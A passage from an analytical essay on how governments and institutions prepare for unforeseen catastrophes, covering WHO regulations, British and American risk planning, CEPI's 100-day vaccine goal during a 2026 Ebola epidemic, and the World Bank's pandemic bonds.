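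Some of the changes turn permission into advice. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks every alteration, shows "may" replaced by "should" in the rule that governments keep the WHO informed about events on which they have too little information to complete the chart. If a government refuses the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO "should" now also share what it knows with other states. Both changes suit unfamiliar dangers, but neither creates a firm duty. The members rejected an "early action alert" for events that fall short of an international emergency. They left Article 43 almost unchanged and gave the Director-General only a role in helping states to settle disputes over restrictions.

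The amendments also created a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. To qualify, an international emergency must be caused by a communicable disease and require rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society. Three harms must also be present or highly likely: wide spread within several countries, more patients than health systems can handle, and substantial social or economic disruption. The Director-General can thus declare a pandemic emergency before these harms occur. But a chemical or radiological disaster cannot qualify, so the highest level of alarm covers fewer kinds of danger than the level below it. The Ebola epidemic of 2026 has not qualified either.

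Amendments to the regulations bind every state that does not reject them within ten months. They therefore take effect more easily than ordinary amendments to the Montreal Protocol, which countries must ratify, but are weaker than the Protocol's adjustments, which bind even states that vote against them. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines did so because they needed parliamentary approval, and they planned to accept the amendments later. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political objections, mainly that the rules interfered with their sovereignty. President Trump had also ordered the United States to leave the WHO, though Phelan and Gostin point out that membership is legally separate from being a party to the regulations.

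### Pathogens in return for vaccines

Laboratories need a new pathogen's genetic sequence, or samples of the pathogen itself, to develop tests and vaccines against it. In 2007, Indonesia refused to share samples of bird flu because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed on a system for sharing influenza viruses and some of the resulting products, but it covers only influenza with pandemic potential.

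WHO members adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. It would extend the exchange to other pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, at least half of that as a donation. The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and no country can ratify the agreement until they agree on the annex, according to Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They missed their first deadline in May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text and that negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027. They plan three more rounds in January, February and March,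 according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

The negotiators have made some progress on how to cover pathogens that nobody has yet found. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the September talks for Third World Network, an advocacy group focused on developing countries. The delegates broadly accepted a list of known pathogens and a risk test for new ones, much as Annex 2 combines named diseases with questions. Most developed countries want the text to introduce these two groups with "including", which would leave room for others. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of", so that they know exactly what they must share. The delegates discussed criteria for the risk test informally, but had not yet taken up the draft clause meant to contain them.

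They disagree more seriously about when the benefits should begin. According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries want samples of pathogens that could cause an international emergency, but would not promise products in return until there is a pandemic emergency. One delegate from a developing country said that developing countries could not accept a duty to share samples and sequences without benefits at the earlier stage. In the Ebola epidemic, for example, thousands of people have died in an international emergency that never became a pandemic emergency, so the 20% share would not have applied even if the agreement had been in force.

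Ignorance of the next disease makes governments more willing to agree to this bargain only if they also cannot tell which side of it they will be on. It probably helped in 2005, when no government knew where the next outbreak would start and any state could imagine itself either as the source or as a neighbour waiting for news. But governments already know which countries have large vaccine industries. Whatever the next disease is, Germany can expect its companies to make the vaccine, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo can expect to wait for it.

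## National risk planning in Britain and the United States

Under the International Health Regulations, every state must have an emergency plan, but each government chooses which emergencies to plan for. British officials keep a list of named risks and plan against one severe version of each. American officials have mostly taken an all-hazards approach, preparing for the tasks that different emergencies share. Both countries are now changing their methods in roughly opposite directions. Since Covid-19, Britain has placed more emphasis on capacities that would help against many kinds of disease. In 2025, the United States decided to move away from all-hazards planning and rank identified risks instead.

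### How Britain turns a risk into a scenario

The British government has assessed the risk of civil emergencies nationally since 2005. Its current assessment is secret, but since 2008 it has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. One department leads on each risk and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. Officials score the scenario for likelihood and harm, and national and local planners then use it to work out what they would need.

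*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, explains how officials chose these scenarios. In 2014 and 2016, they excluded any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019, they excluded any with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over the next one to two years. Each scenario also had to represent the consequences of the whole group of risks it stood for.

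An unforeseen danger cannot be put on such a list, however likely it is, because nobody can write the scenario. Ord's estimate for unforeseen human-made risks is 1 in 30 over a century, or about 1 in 3,000 a year, so taken together they would easily pass the likelihood test. The method helps against them only if their consequences happen to resemble those of a danger that somebody did describe.

For infectious diseases, officials wrote two scenarios. One was an influenza pandemic and the other was an outbreak of some new disease.

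| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from a new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The health department took its figures for a new disease from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. Its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called such an outbreak probable but warned that nobody could yet say more about its likelihood or impact. The resulting single scenario omitted this warning. By June 2023, Hallett reports, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the United Kingdom. That is over a thousand times the figure for a new disease and about a quarter of the figure for influenza.

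### A plan to cope with influenza

Britain's only national pandemic strategy was written in 2011 for influenza. Its planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, which would mean 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Under the strategy, local planners were asked to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

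These numbers describe an epidemic that nobody tries to stop. According to the strategy, containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible, so it planned for hospitals under strain and many deaths. The government was expected to encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives.

The planners for new diseases assumed the opposite, that basic contact tracing would end the outbreak. Contact tracers find the people a patient may have infected and ask them to stay away from others. Britain therefore had plans to trace contacts for a disease that infected a few thousand people and hospital plans for one that infected 30 million, but no plan to trace contacts during a pandemic. Hallett concludes that neither set of plans covered Covid-19.

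Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that planning to cope with the disaster instead of preventing it was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. He had a motive to blame a policy he had inherited, though he had also left it unchanged for 18 months. But he is probably right, because a national system for testing and isolating people would have helped against either virus, even if officials had built it only for influenza.

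Ministers practically abandoned the strategy once Covid-19 arrived. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home, though they had no guidelines for such a measure and the Treasury had no plan for its economic effects. Officials later wrote that lockdown partly caused a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020.

Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, had noted a concern that people would mistake the reasonable worst case for a prediction. Something similar seems to have happened in 2020. Lord Sedwill, then Britain's most senior civil servant, told the Covid inquiry that officials focused too much on whether the worst case would occur and too little on what was likely, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

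Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the risk assessments, defended the system. She said that officials could not plan for everything, so they used scenarios to decide which capabilities to build and expected to adapt those capabilities in an emergency. Her staff did not have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios, and more scenarios would not have removed the need to adapt. But in this case officials had too little in place to adapt. For more than a decade, the assessments cited a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for it, it received only interim plans from two health agencies, and it was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

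### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Hallett found that a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of a pandemic was foreseeable, and that leaving it out of the assessments was a fundamental error. SARS had already spread between countries, and MERS, another dangerous coronavirus, had caused a large outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015. Several witnesses and departments had described the pandemic to the inquiry as a black swan, a catastrophe so far outside experience that nobody could have expected it, but Hallett rejected this description.

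Nobody could have described the particular virus in 2019, but officials could have planned for a respiratory virus that spread as easily as influenza, killed more people than a normal influenza season and had no vaccine at first. Britain's experience is therefore good evidence about planning that is too narrow, but much weaker evidence about dangers of a kind that nobody has conceived.

Hallett recommended that British governments stop relying on a single worst case for each risk. She said they should assess a wider range of scenarios, consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to handle it, and examine how several risks might combine. She also agreed with a 2021 review by the Royal Academy of Engineering that governments should not set priorities mainly by likelihood. A wider range of scenarios would have covered a coronavirus, but it would still have been limited to scenarios that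 somebody had thought of.

Replacing specific risks with general ones can fail too. In 2019, the Welsh Government's internal risk register grouped all civil emergencies under the term "disruption event" and did not specifically consider pandemic influenza. Andrew Goodall, later the Welsh Government's most senior official, admitted to the inquiry that the risks were too generalised and had probably given inappropriate assurance. Officials who plan for disruption in general still have to specify how many nurses, laboratories or food deliveries it would require.

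### What Britain has changed

In its response of January 2025, the UK Government (2025) agreed that it should not plan from one reasonable worst-case scenario in isolation, but it kept that scenario as the benchmark for building general response capabilities. Hallett wanted to abolish the system of lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole country. The government kept the system but gave a larger role to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government. It also promised to try out, by 2026, a method of assessing risks by how well prepared the country is for them instead of by how likely they are.

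This last idea could help most with unforeseen dangers. Officials can work out how many patients the hospitals could isolate without first naming a danger, which they would have to do to estimate its likelihood. The answer may also expose a weakness that matters in many emergencies, even if each is unlikely.

The government published a new National Risk Register in the same month, with 89 risks. Since 2023 the register has described a pandemic in general terms instead of assuming influenza. However, the worst case in the 2023 edition still assumed that nobody controlled the spread. Half the population would fall ill and up to 840,000 people would die, which is almost exactly the result of the 2011 calculation.

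In July 2025 the government followed the register with a Resilience Action Plan, which committed ministers to measuring the country's resilience continuously, helping the public and businesses to prepare, and strengthening the public bodies that handle emergencies. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), updated on the day the plan came out, marks Hallett's recommendation for a simpler committee structure as closed, though a new committee is much easier to verify than an improvement in the country's ability to handle a surprise.

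Health officials have made a more useful change by planning for the ways diseases spread. The government's response promised separate plans for diseases caught through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by contact, or from carriers such as mosquitoes. Planners can prepare masks and ventilation for an airborne disease without knowing which organism causes it. They still have to assume that the disease will spread in a known way, but this is a far weaker assumption than that it will be influenza.

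The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 document in 2026, with about £1 billion of investment in health protection to support it, according to HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*. The strategy draws on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, which the government held in autumn 2025 and called the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary statements, lists exercise days on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October. Every government department took part, as did the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

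The exercise used an imaginary new enterovirus from a fictional island instead of influenza, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. The scenario tested whether officials could manage without the influenza plan, but not how they would cope with a real surprise, because they knew the dates in advance and knew the emergency would be a pandemic.

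Few results from Pegasus are public so far, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it showed that Britain was ready. Before Pegasus, 17 of the local groups that coordinate emergency services took part in a smaller exercise called Solaris and complained of inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that officials would practise the recovery phase that summer and publish a full report in the winter, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* call for a report within three months of the end of an exercise. A winter report would probably miss that deadline even if the three months were counted from the recovery phase, and it would come more than a year after the last of the three autumn days.

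### The American all-hazards approach

American emergency planners developed the all-hazards approach in the late 1970s. Until then, separate agencies had prepared for nuclear attack, floods and other disasters. President Carter merged many of them into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979. Sociologists who studied disasters had found that many of the problems were the same whatever the cause. After an earthquake, a chemical explosion or a bomb, somebody has to warn the public, treat the injured, shelter people who have lost their homes and restore electricity.

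The US federal government has organised its disaster response around 15 functions, including transport, communications, public health and mass care. Planners write one general plan and add supplements for hazards that need special treatment, such as radiation. They can write most of the plan without knowing what the next disaster will be.

The Stafford Act of 1988 also leaves the cause of an emergency open. It allows the president to declare an emergency whenever, in the president's judgement, states need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe. In March 2020 President Trump used this power nationwide for Covid-19. No president had used it for a pandemic before, but Congress did not have to amend the law first.

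Planners still have to guess the effects. American states help one another after a hurricane by sending crews and equipment from places the storm missed. In 2020 all fifty states were under a disaster declaration at once for the first time, and few had anything to spare. A plan based on the effects that past disasters had in common can fail if a new disaster affects everybody at the same time.

All-hazards planning is also weaker at prevention, because stopping a danger before it causes harm usually requires knowing how it works. Response depends less on the cause, and a field hospital can treat people hurt by almost anything. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2005 that terrorist attacks and natural disasters require much the same capabilities for response and recovery, but differ most in the capabilities needed to prevent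 them.

All-hazards planners also gave some dangers more attention than others. In 2005, the year Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the US federal government was using 15 scenarios to decide what emergency workers needed, and 12 of them were terrorist attacks. The attacks of September 2001 had shaped these plans, much as SARS shaped the British ones.

### A law on global catastrophes

Congress tried to extend emergency planning to much larger disasters with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, passed as part of a defence bill. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back on a global scale. It required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess such risks that could occur in the next 30 years, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, very large volcanic eruptions, sudden climate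 change and threats from emerging technologies.

RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. It covered the five specific dangers on Congress's list and used artificial intelligence to represent emerging technologies. The researchers concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase over the following decade. They could estimate the chance of an asteroid impact fairly well but had no comparable record for AI.

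Congress's phrase "emerging technologies" could include an invention that nobody has made yet. But analysts can estimate likelihood and consequences only for a specific technology, so they narrowed the category to a named danger during the assessment. British planners narrow a group of risks in the same way when they let one scenario represent it.

The Act also called for a strategy that depends much less on knowing the cause of a catastrophe. Officials had to add it to the government's existing emergency plans and explain how they would provide food, water, shelter, health care and public safety after a catastrophe. They were then supposed to test it in an exercise. People need food whether a volcano, a war or an unknown technology has cut off the supply, so the strategy could help even against a danger the assessment had missed.

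Officials were supposed to attach this strategy to the federal operational plans named in the Act, which are based on a presidential directive from 2011. Five months after RAND published its assessment, a new executive order put that directive on a list of policies to revise, rescind or replace. An executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so the duty to produce the strategy remained. But neither the order nor the resilience strategy that followed it mentions the Act, the assessment or the strategy for basic needs.

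### The move to ranked risks

*Executive Order 14239*, which President Trump signed on 18 March 2025, directed officials to move preparedness policy away from an all-hazards approach. It gave them 90 days to publish a national resilience strategy and 240 days to coordinate a National Risk Register, which would quantify the risks to American infrastructure and its users. The figures would then guide the federal budget, the intelligence agencies and investment by states and companies.

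The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) appeared in June, about a year late. The register was due in November 2025, but the strategy still describes it as yet to be implemented. The White House argues that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" because disasters cost taxpayers more and more. It also says the approach suits isolated emergencies, not disruption that spreads through many systems, and has made the federal government pay for even routine incidents. Officials are to measure risks using realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios".

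The strategy also moves responsibility to states, companies and families. States are to pay for their own emergency staff and stockpiles, and Washington is to concentrate on events that no state could handle alone. An unforeseen catastrophe would probably be such an event, but local hospitals and fire departments would still respond first, and poorer states may have less to spend on them.

Rising costs do not show that all-hazards planning has failed, because disasters also cost more when people build more houses on coasts and in dry forests, or when storms become more severe. To blame the planning method, the White House would have to show that spending with better-ranked priorities would have cost less for the same damage. The strategy does not make that comparison. It also does not rank any risks or give any probabilities, so nobody can yet judge how the new method will work.

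The White House strategy criticises all-hazards planning, but much of the capacity it proposes is generic, including factories that can increase production in an emergency, secure communications, reliable stockpiles and ways to mobilise private equipment quickly. All of these would help against dangers missing from the register. How much the strategy differs from all-hazards planning in practice will depend on whether officials fund these measures for their general usefulness or only when a listed risk justifies the cost.

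### Whether planners should rank risks

A government has a limited budget, and officials who use a ranked list have to explain why they bought one safeguard and not another. Legislators can then check whether the spending reduced the risk. It is harder to hold anyone accountable for general preparedness, as the Welsh register showed. Many dangers also need specialised equipment, such as an antidote to nerve gas, which is no use in a flood. Wildavsky's warning about the cost of guarding against every imaginable evil also supports the White House on this point.

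The main objection is that planners cannot rank a risk that is not on their list. Suppose a city can afford either a flood barrier or a team of emergency medical staff. Each year there is a 2% chance of a flood in which the barrier would save 1,000 lives, so it saves an average of 20 lives a year. The medical team would save 300 lives in any of four other listed emergencies, each with a 1% annual chance, so it saves an average of 12. A planner who counts only the listed risks would buy the barrier. But if there is also a 3% annual chance of an unlisted emergency in which the team would save 300 lives, the team saves another 9 a year, or 21 in all, and is the better choice.

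These numbers are invented, and the objection does not settle the matter because the planner has no data for the 3%. At 2%, the barrier would be the better choice again. Supporters of generic capacity can always assume a higher chance of surprise, and supporters of the list can leave it at zero. Zero is surely too low, though, since governments have faced dangers that were on nobody's list.

The American register may have an extra gap. The order's phrase "natural and malign risks" covers hurricanes and hostile states but doesn't clearly cover accidents with new technology. The inventors of CFCs meant no harm, and a mirror bacterium that escaped from a university laboratory would be neither natural nor malign. Officials may interpret the phrase broadly, and parts of the strategy refer to any hazard. But if officials follow the order's wording, they could omit the kind of danger that has been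 hardest to foresee.

Better ranking would have helped Britain in 2020, since officials could easily have added a coronavirus pandemic to their list of risks. Britain's failure therefore does not prove that ranking is wrong. It is more direct evidence about how officials use a list. They let influenza represent all pandemics and did not build the capacity to test and trace, which they would have needed for most other pandemics.

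The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, examines this missing capacity. Scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but for several months Britain had no system for using it widely, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. Officials did not know how much testing private and public laboratories could do. They eventually built a system that the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called extremely effective. She found that Singapore, Australia and Germany were better prepared and had markedly lower death rates in the first six months. These countries differed from Britain in many other ways, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that preparation lowered their death rates.

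Comparing Britain with the United States does not show which method works better. By mid-2023, both countries had officially recorded roughly 3.4 Covid-19 deaths per 1,000 people, though they count deaths differently. The United States also had influenza plans alongside its all-hazards system, so its results do not test that system alone.

Governments could meet the demand for accountability without naming a danger if they set targets for tasks. A health ministry could promise that, within a month of receiving a test for any new disease, its laboratories will be able to process a million samples a week. Auditors could check the staff and machines, and an unannounced exercise with a harmless sample could show how long the work takes. Officials would still have to guess which tasks will matter, but they could give priority to those that recur most often across a ranked list of known risks.

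## Vaccines and money for a disease not yet known

British officials planned in detail for influenza and then faced a coronavirus. Other institutions have tried to prepare for an epidemic without assuming which disease will cause it. Some maintain laboratories, trial sites and factories that can switch to a new virus at short notice. The World Bank instead arranged for poor countries to receive money automatically once an outbreak met preset criteria.

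### Disease X

In February 2018, the WHO met in Geneva to revise its list of the diseases that most urgently needed research. The list is part of a programme to shorten the wait for tests, vaccines and treatments after an emergency declaration, according to WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018). Alongside known diseases such as Zika, the experts listed "Disease X", meaning a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen "currently unknown to cause human disease". Healio's *WHO prioritizes ‘Disease X’ in R&D blueprint* (2018) quotes the WHO as saying it wanted to encourage research that would be useful against many diseases and, as far as possible, against an unknown one. Funders who pay only for work on named diseases have little reason to support such research.

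Less than two years later, a virus that fitted the description appeared in Wuhan. Experts at the 2018 meeting had considered listing dangerous coronaviruses other than SARS and MERS, but only recommended watching them, according to the WHO text reproduced by Medical Dialogues. The vaccine developers of 2020 relied mostly on earlier work against named diseases, including SARS, MERS and Zika, and the Disease X entry was too recent to contribute much.

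### A vaccine in 100 days

Governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to fund vaccines that companies have little commercial reason to develop. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready for first use and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, a goal the G7 endorsed in 2021. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) explains how this could work.

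Most of the work would come before the outbreak. Fewer than 30 families of viruses are known to cause disease in people. Scientists would develop prototype vaccines against representative viruses from the most dangerous families, learning which part of each virus the immune system should attack. They would make these prototypes using platforms, which are production methods that stay nearly the same when the target changes. An mRNA vaccine, for example, carries genetic instructions that human cells use to make a viral protein, so a manufacturer can switch to a new virus by changing the instructions. CEPI also wants standing networks of trial sites and laboratories, and "warm" factories that make other products between outbreaks but can switch to the needed vaccine within days or weeks.

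When an outbreak starts, developers would spend about 30 days adapting a prototype vaccine and making the first doses. The design might take two days if a suitable prototype exists. Developers would then test the vaccine in a growing number of volunteers for 60 days, and regulators would review it in about 10 days. The table compares this plan with the two fastest Covid-19 vaccines, counting from 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

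| Step | CEPI's plan | Moderna | Pfizer–BioNTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| First volunteer injected | About day 30 | Day 65 | Day 103 |
| Large trial of whether the vaccine works | Not needed before first authorisation | Began on day 198 | Began on day 198 |
| First authorisation by a major regulator | Day 100 | Day 342 | Day 326 |

Pfizer's vaccine took 128 days to go from the start of its large trial to authorisation, so it would have missed the 100-day target even if everything before that trial had taken no time. CEPI estimated that developers who combined all the best practices of 2020 would still need 250 to 300 days if regulators required a completed large trial.

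The 100-day goal depends as much on regulators' willingness to accept weaker evidence as on faster science. Regulators would have to authorise a vaccine once it produced a strong immune response, before anyone had shown that it prevented disease. They already do something similar for seasonal influenza vaccines, but they have decades of experience with those. For a new disease, nobody knows at first what level of antibodies protects people. CEPI would accept this risk only for a very dangerous disease, and would offer the vaccine first to the people most at risk.

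Earlier work on coronaviruses saved time mainly at the start. Researchers studying SARS and MERS had learned to hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna used this knowledge, and safety data from its vaccines against other viruses, to make its first batch by day 42. CEPI found that each stage of vaccine development traditionally takes about a year or more. By that standard, Moderna and Pfizer saved at least eight months before the first injection, though some of that was due to urgency and money.

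They saved even more time in the later stages. The large trials took about four months instead of the usual 26 to 48, and regulatory review took less than a month instead of a year. Governments had paid companies to run several stages at once, and so many people were catching the virus that the trials soon produced results. Prototype vaccines would not recreate either condition.

CEPI's *What will it take?* calculates that a Covid-19 vaccine available after 100 days would have arrived in April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases, instead of in December, when it had recorded almost 70 million. That comparison probably overstates the benefit, because many infections went uncounted in April, when few countries could test widely. Factories would also have needed months to make enough doses for more than a small part of the world.

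### Two outbreaks in 2026

In May 2026, an outbreak on a cruise ship drew attention to hantaviruses, which people usually catch from rodents. Scientists have known about these viruses for decades, but a British team working with researchers in Texas and South Africa had tested its vaccine only in animals, according to 10News' *Researchers work to develop hantavirus vaccine*. A month later, Gavi's *Could a hantavirus vaccine be on the horizon?* described an mRNA vaccine that had protected animals against the Andes hantavirus after a single dose. Under CEPI's plan, developers would have taken vaccines like these into human trials before an outbreak.

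The Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was a fuller test. Its cause, the Bundibugyo virus, is a filovirus, one of the virus families that vaccine researchers know best. A licensed vaccine, Ervebo, protects against the more common Zaire type of Ebola, but Bundibugyo differs genetically from Zaire by 30–32%, according to WHO (2026).

This difference also delayed detection. *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, reports that cases took substantially longer to confirm because GeneXpert, the device most health workers in the area used, detects the Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo. The tests gave false reassurance, and the number of deaths raised the alarm instead. The WHO's timeline records an alert on social media on 5 May about some 50 deaths in the town of Mongbwalu.

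Within three days of the WHO declaring an emergency on 17 May, CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, trial specialists and manufacturers, and within two weeks it had funded three vaccine developers. The Serum Institute of India then took only 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of Oxford University's candidate, which uses a harmless virus to carry the genetic instructions. Lurie and Kelland (2026), who work for CEPI and were appealing for money, report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the first volunteers were injected 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic.

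By day 100, two vaccines were in early human trials and none had been authorised. The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial on 30 November, after more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

Oxford had used the same technology against Covid-19. Counting from the day the WHO first heard of each outbreak, Oxford injected its first volunteer on day 80 in 2026, compared with day 114 in 2020. But it did not begin a trial large enough to test efficacy until day 209 in 2026, compared with day 149 in 2020.

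CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) describes some of the obstacles. Developers had no substantial data on Bundibugyo vaccines made with the fastest platforms, and laboratories could not measure immune responses quickly. They had blood samples from survivors but lost time arranging to move them across borders. In August, CEPI still needed $128 million and warned that late-stage trials would be delayed without it. Fighting in eastern Congo made a trial there much harder than one in Britain, so poor preparation does not explain all of the slower progress. Still, Bundibugyo was a known virus from a well-studied family, and a less familiar one would probably have taken longer.

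### Cuts in quiet years

Funders have to keep paying for generic capacity when there is no emergency. In August 2025, the US health department announced it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Earlier that year it had cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against infections of the upper airways and that the money should go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate.

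A broad vaccine against known viruses cannot replace a method that can be aimed quickly at a new one, though the protection mRNA vaccines give against catching Covid-19 does fade within months. They protect better against severe disease. The cancelled projects mostly concerned respiratory viruses, so they might not have helped against Ebola. Moderna developed its Bundibugyo vaccine with up to $58.5 million from CEPI, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). The US State Department is among the funders of CEPI's Bundibugyo programme, so the United States has not withdrawn completely.

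The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which monitors progress towards the 100-day goal, is due to close at the end of February, according to its *100 Days Mission clock* (2026).

### Bonds that pay out in an epidemic

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, donors took months to provide money on a large scale. The World Bank therefore set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 and sold pandemic bonds the following year. Investors who bought the bonds lent money for three years at high interest. If an epidemic met certain conditions, they lost some or all of the money, which then went to poor countries affected by the disease. Insurance companies took on the same risk through contracts called swaps. Donors paid the premiums for this cover.

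The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the total cover as $425 million, split into two classes. Class A, worth $275 million, covered new pandemic influenza viruses and, for a sixth of its value, coronaviruses. Class B, worth $150 million, covered coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, and filoviruses such as Ebola. Class B investors ran a greater risk of losing their money and earned 11.1 percentage points above a standard bank lending rate, compared with 6.5 for Class A (World Bank, 2017).

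A coronavirus could therefore release at most $45.84 million (a sixth of $275 million) plus all $150 million of Class B. The bonds and swaps paid this maximum, $195.84 million, for Covid-19.

The conditions concerned the size, spread and growth of an outbreak. The table shows when each epidemic met the main ones.

| Condition | Ebola in Congo, 2018–2020 | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks since the start | October 2018 | Late March 2020 |
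| 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank loans | By the end of 2018 | Early February 2020 |
| At least 20 deaths in each of two countries | Never | By the end of February 2020 |
| Cases growing fast enough | Made no difference | Week beginning 31 March 2020 |

In 2017 Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, promised that cash would go out with the first case of Ebola, according to *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (Insurance Journal, 2020). *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out* (Financial Advisor, 2019) reported that the bonds had not paid out, and investors were still collecting interest, when the disease had killed more than 1,800 people in Congo. The epidemic eventually killed nearly 2,300 people, but only a handful of them died in Uganda, the only other country it reached. It did not qualify for the money because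 health workers had limited its spread across the border.

The automatic part of the facility, which followed the formula, did not pay for Ebola, but a committee could use its own judgement to release money from a separate cash fund. It released $61.4 million to help Congo with two Ebola outbreaks, $11.4 million in 2018 and $50 million in 2019.

Covid-19 met the conditions on deaths and spread long before the 12 weeks ended. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond* reported in April 2020 that it then failed the first growth test. On 17 April, when the world had recorded more than 2 million cases, the company that did the calculations confirmed that the virus had met every condition. Ten days later, the facility divided the money among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, and completed the transfers by the end of September.

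The World Bank points out that when the conditions were met, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total. For them, the money was perhaps not as late as it seems from the global figures. But they had few tests, so the true number of infections was certainly higher.

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and the cover paid out $195.84 million, or about $1.83 for every dollar of premium. It was a good purchase as insurance, but it failed at its original purpose of delivering money early enough to stop an outbreak from growing. The World Bank did not renew the bonds when they expired in July 2020.

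### Why use a formula at all

Officials who decide case by case can also be slow and swayed by politics, as the WHO was over Ebola in 2014. The World Bank's Michael Bennett argued that the facility could have provided about $100 million for West Africa as early as July 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks*. Donors did not provide that much until three months later, when deaths had risen tenfold. Bennett's claim is plausible because Ebola had killed hundreds of people in three countries by July. The facility's designers had written a formula that would have released money in the previous epidemic.

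GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* accepts that the bonds were badly designed but defends the general idea of insuring against disasters through investors. Better payout conditions could have helped. The Congolese epidemic, for example, might have qualified in late 2018 without the rule about a second country.

But insurance has a more basic problem with early action: it is most useful for rare events, and in an epidemic that usually means waiting until the outbreak is large. Suppose donors want $150 million of cover. If the chance of a payout is 2% a year, a fair premium is $3 million a year. If the conditions are loose enough that any small outbreak qualifies, and the chance rises to 50%, the fair premium is $75 million a year, before the investors' profit. Donors would then do better to keep the cash ready themselves. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist,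 similarly argued that the designers had to make payouts unlikely in order to attract investors.

Investors also need to estimate their chance of losing money. The World Bank based its conditions on historical data for the diseases covered, and no such data exist for an unknown disease. The designers avoided part of this problem by covering all coronaviruses instead of only SARS and MERS, so a new coronavirus could qualify in 2020. A new hantavirus would not have triggered a payout, however many people it killed, because hantaviruses were not covered.

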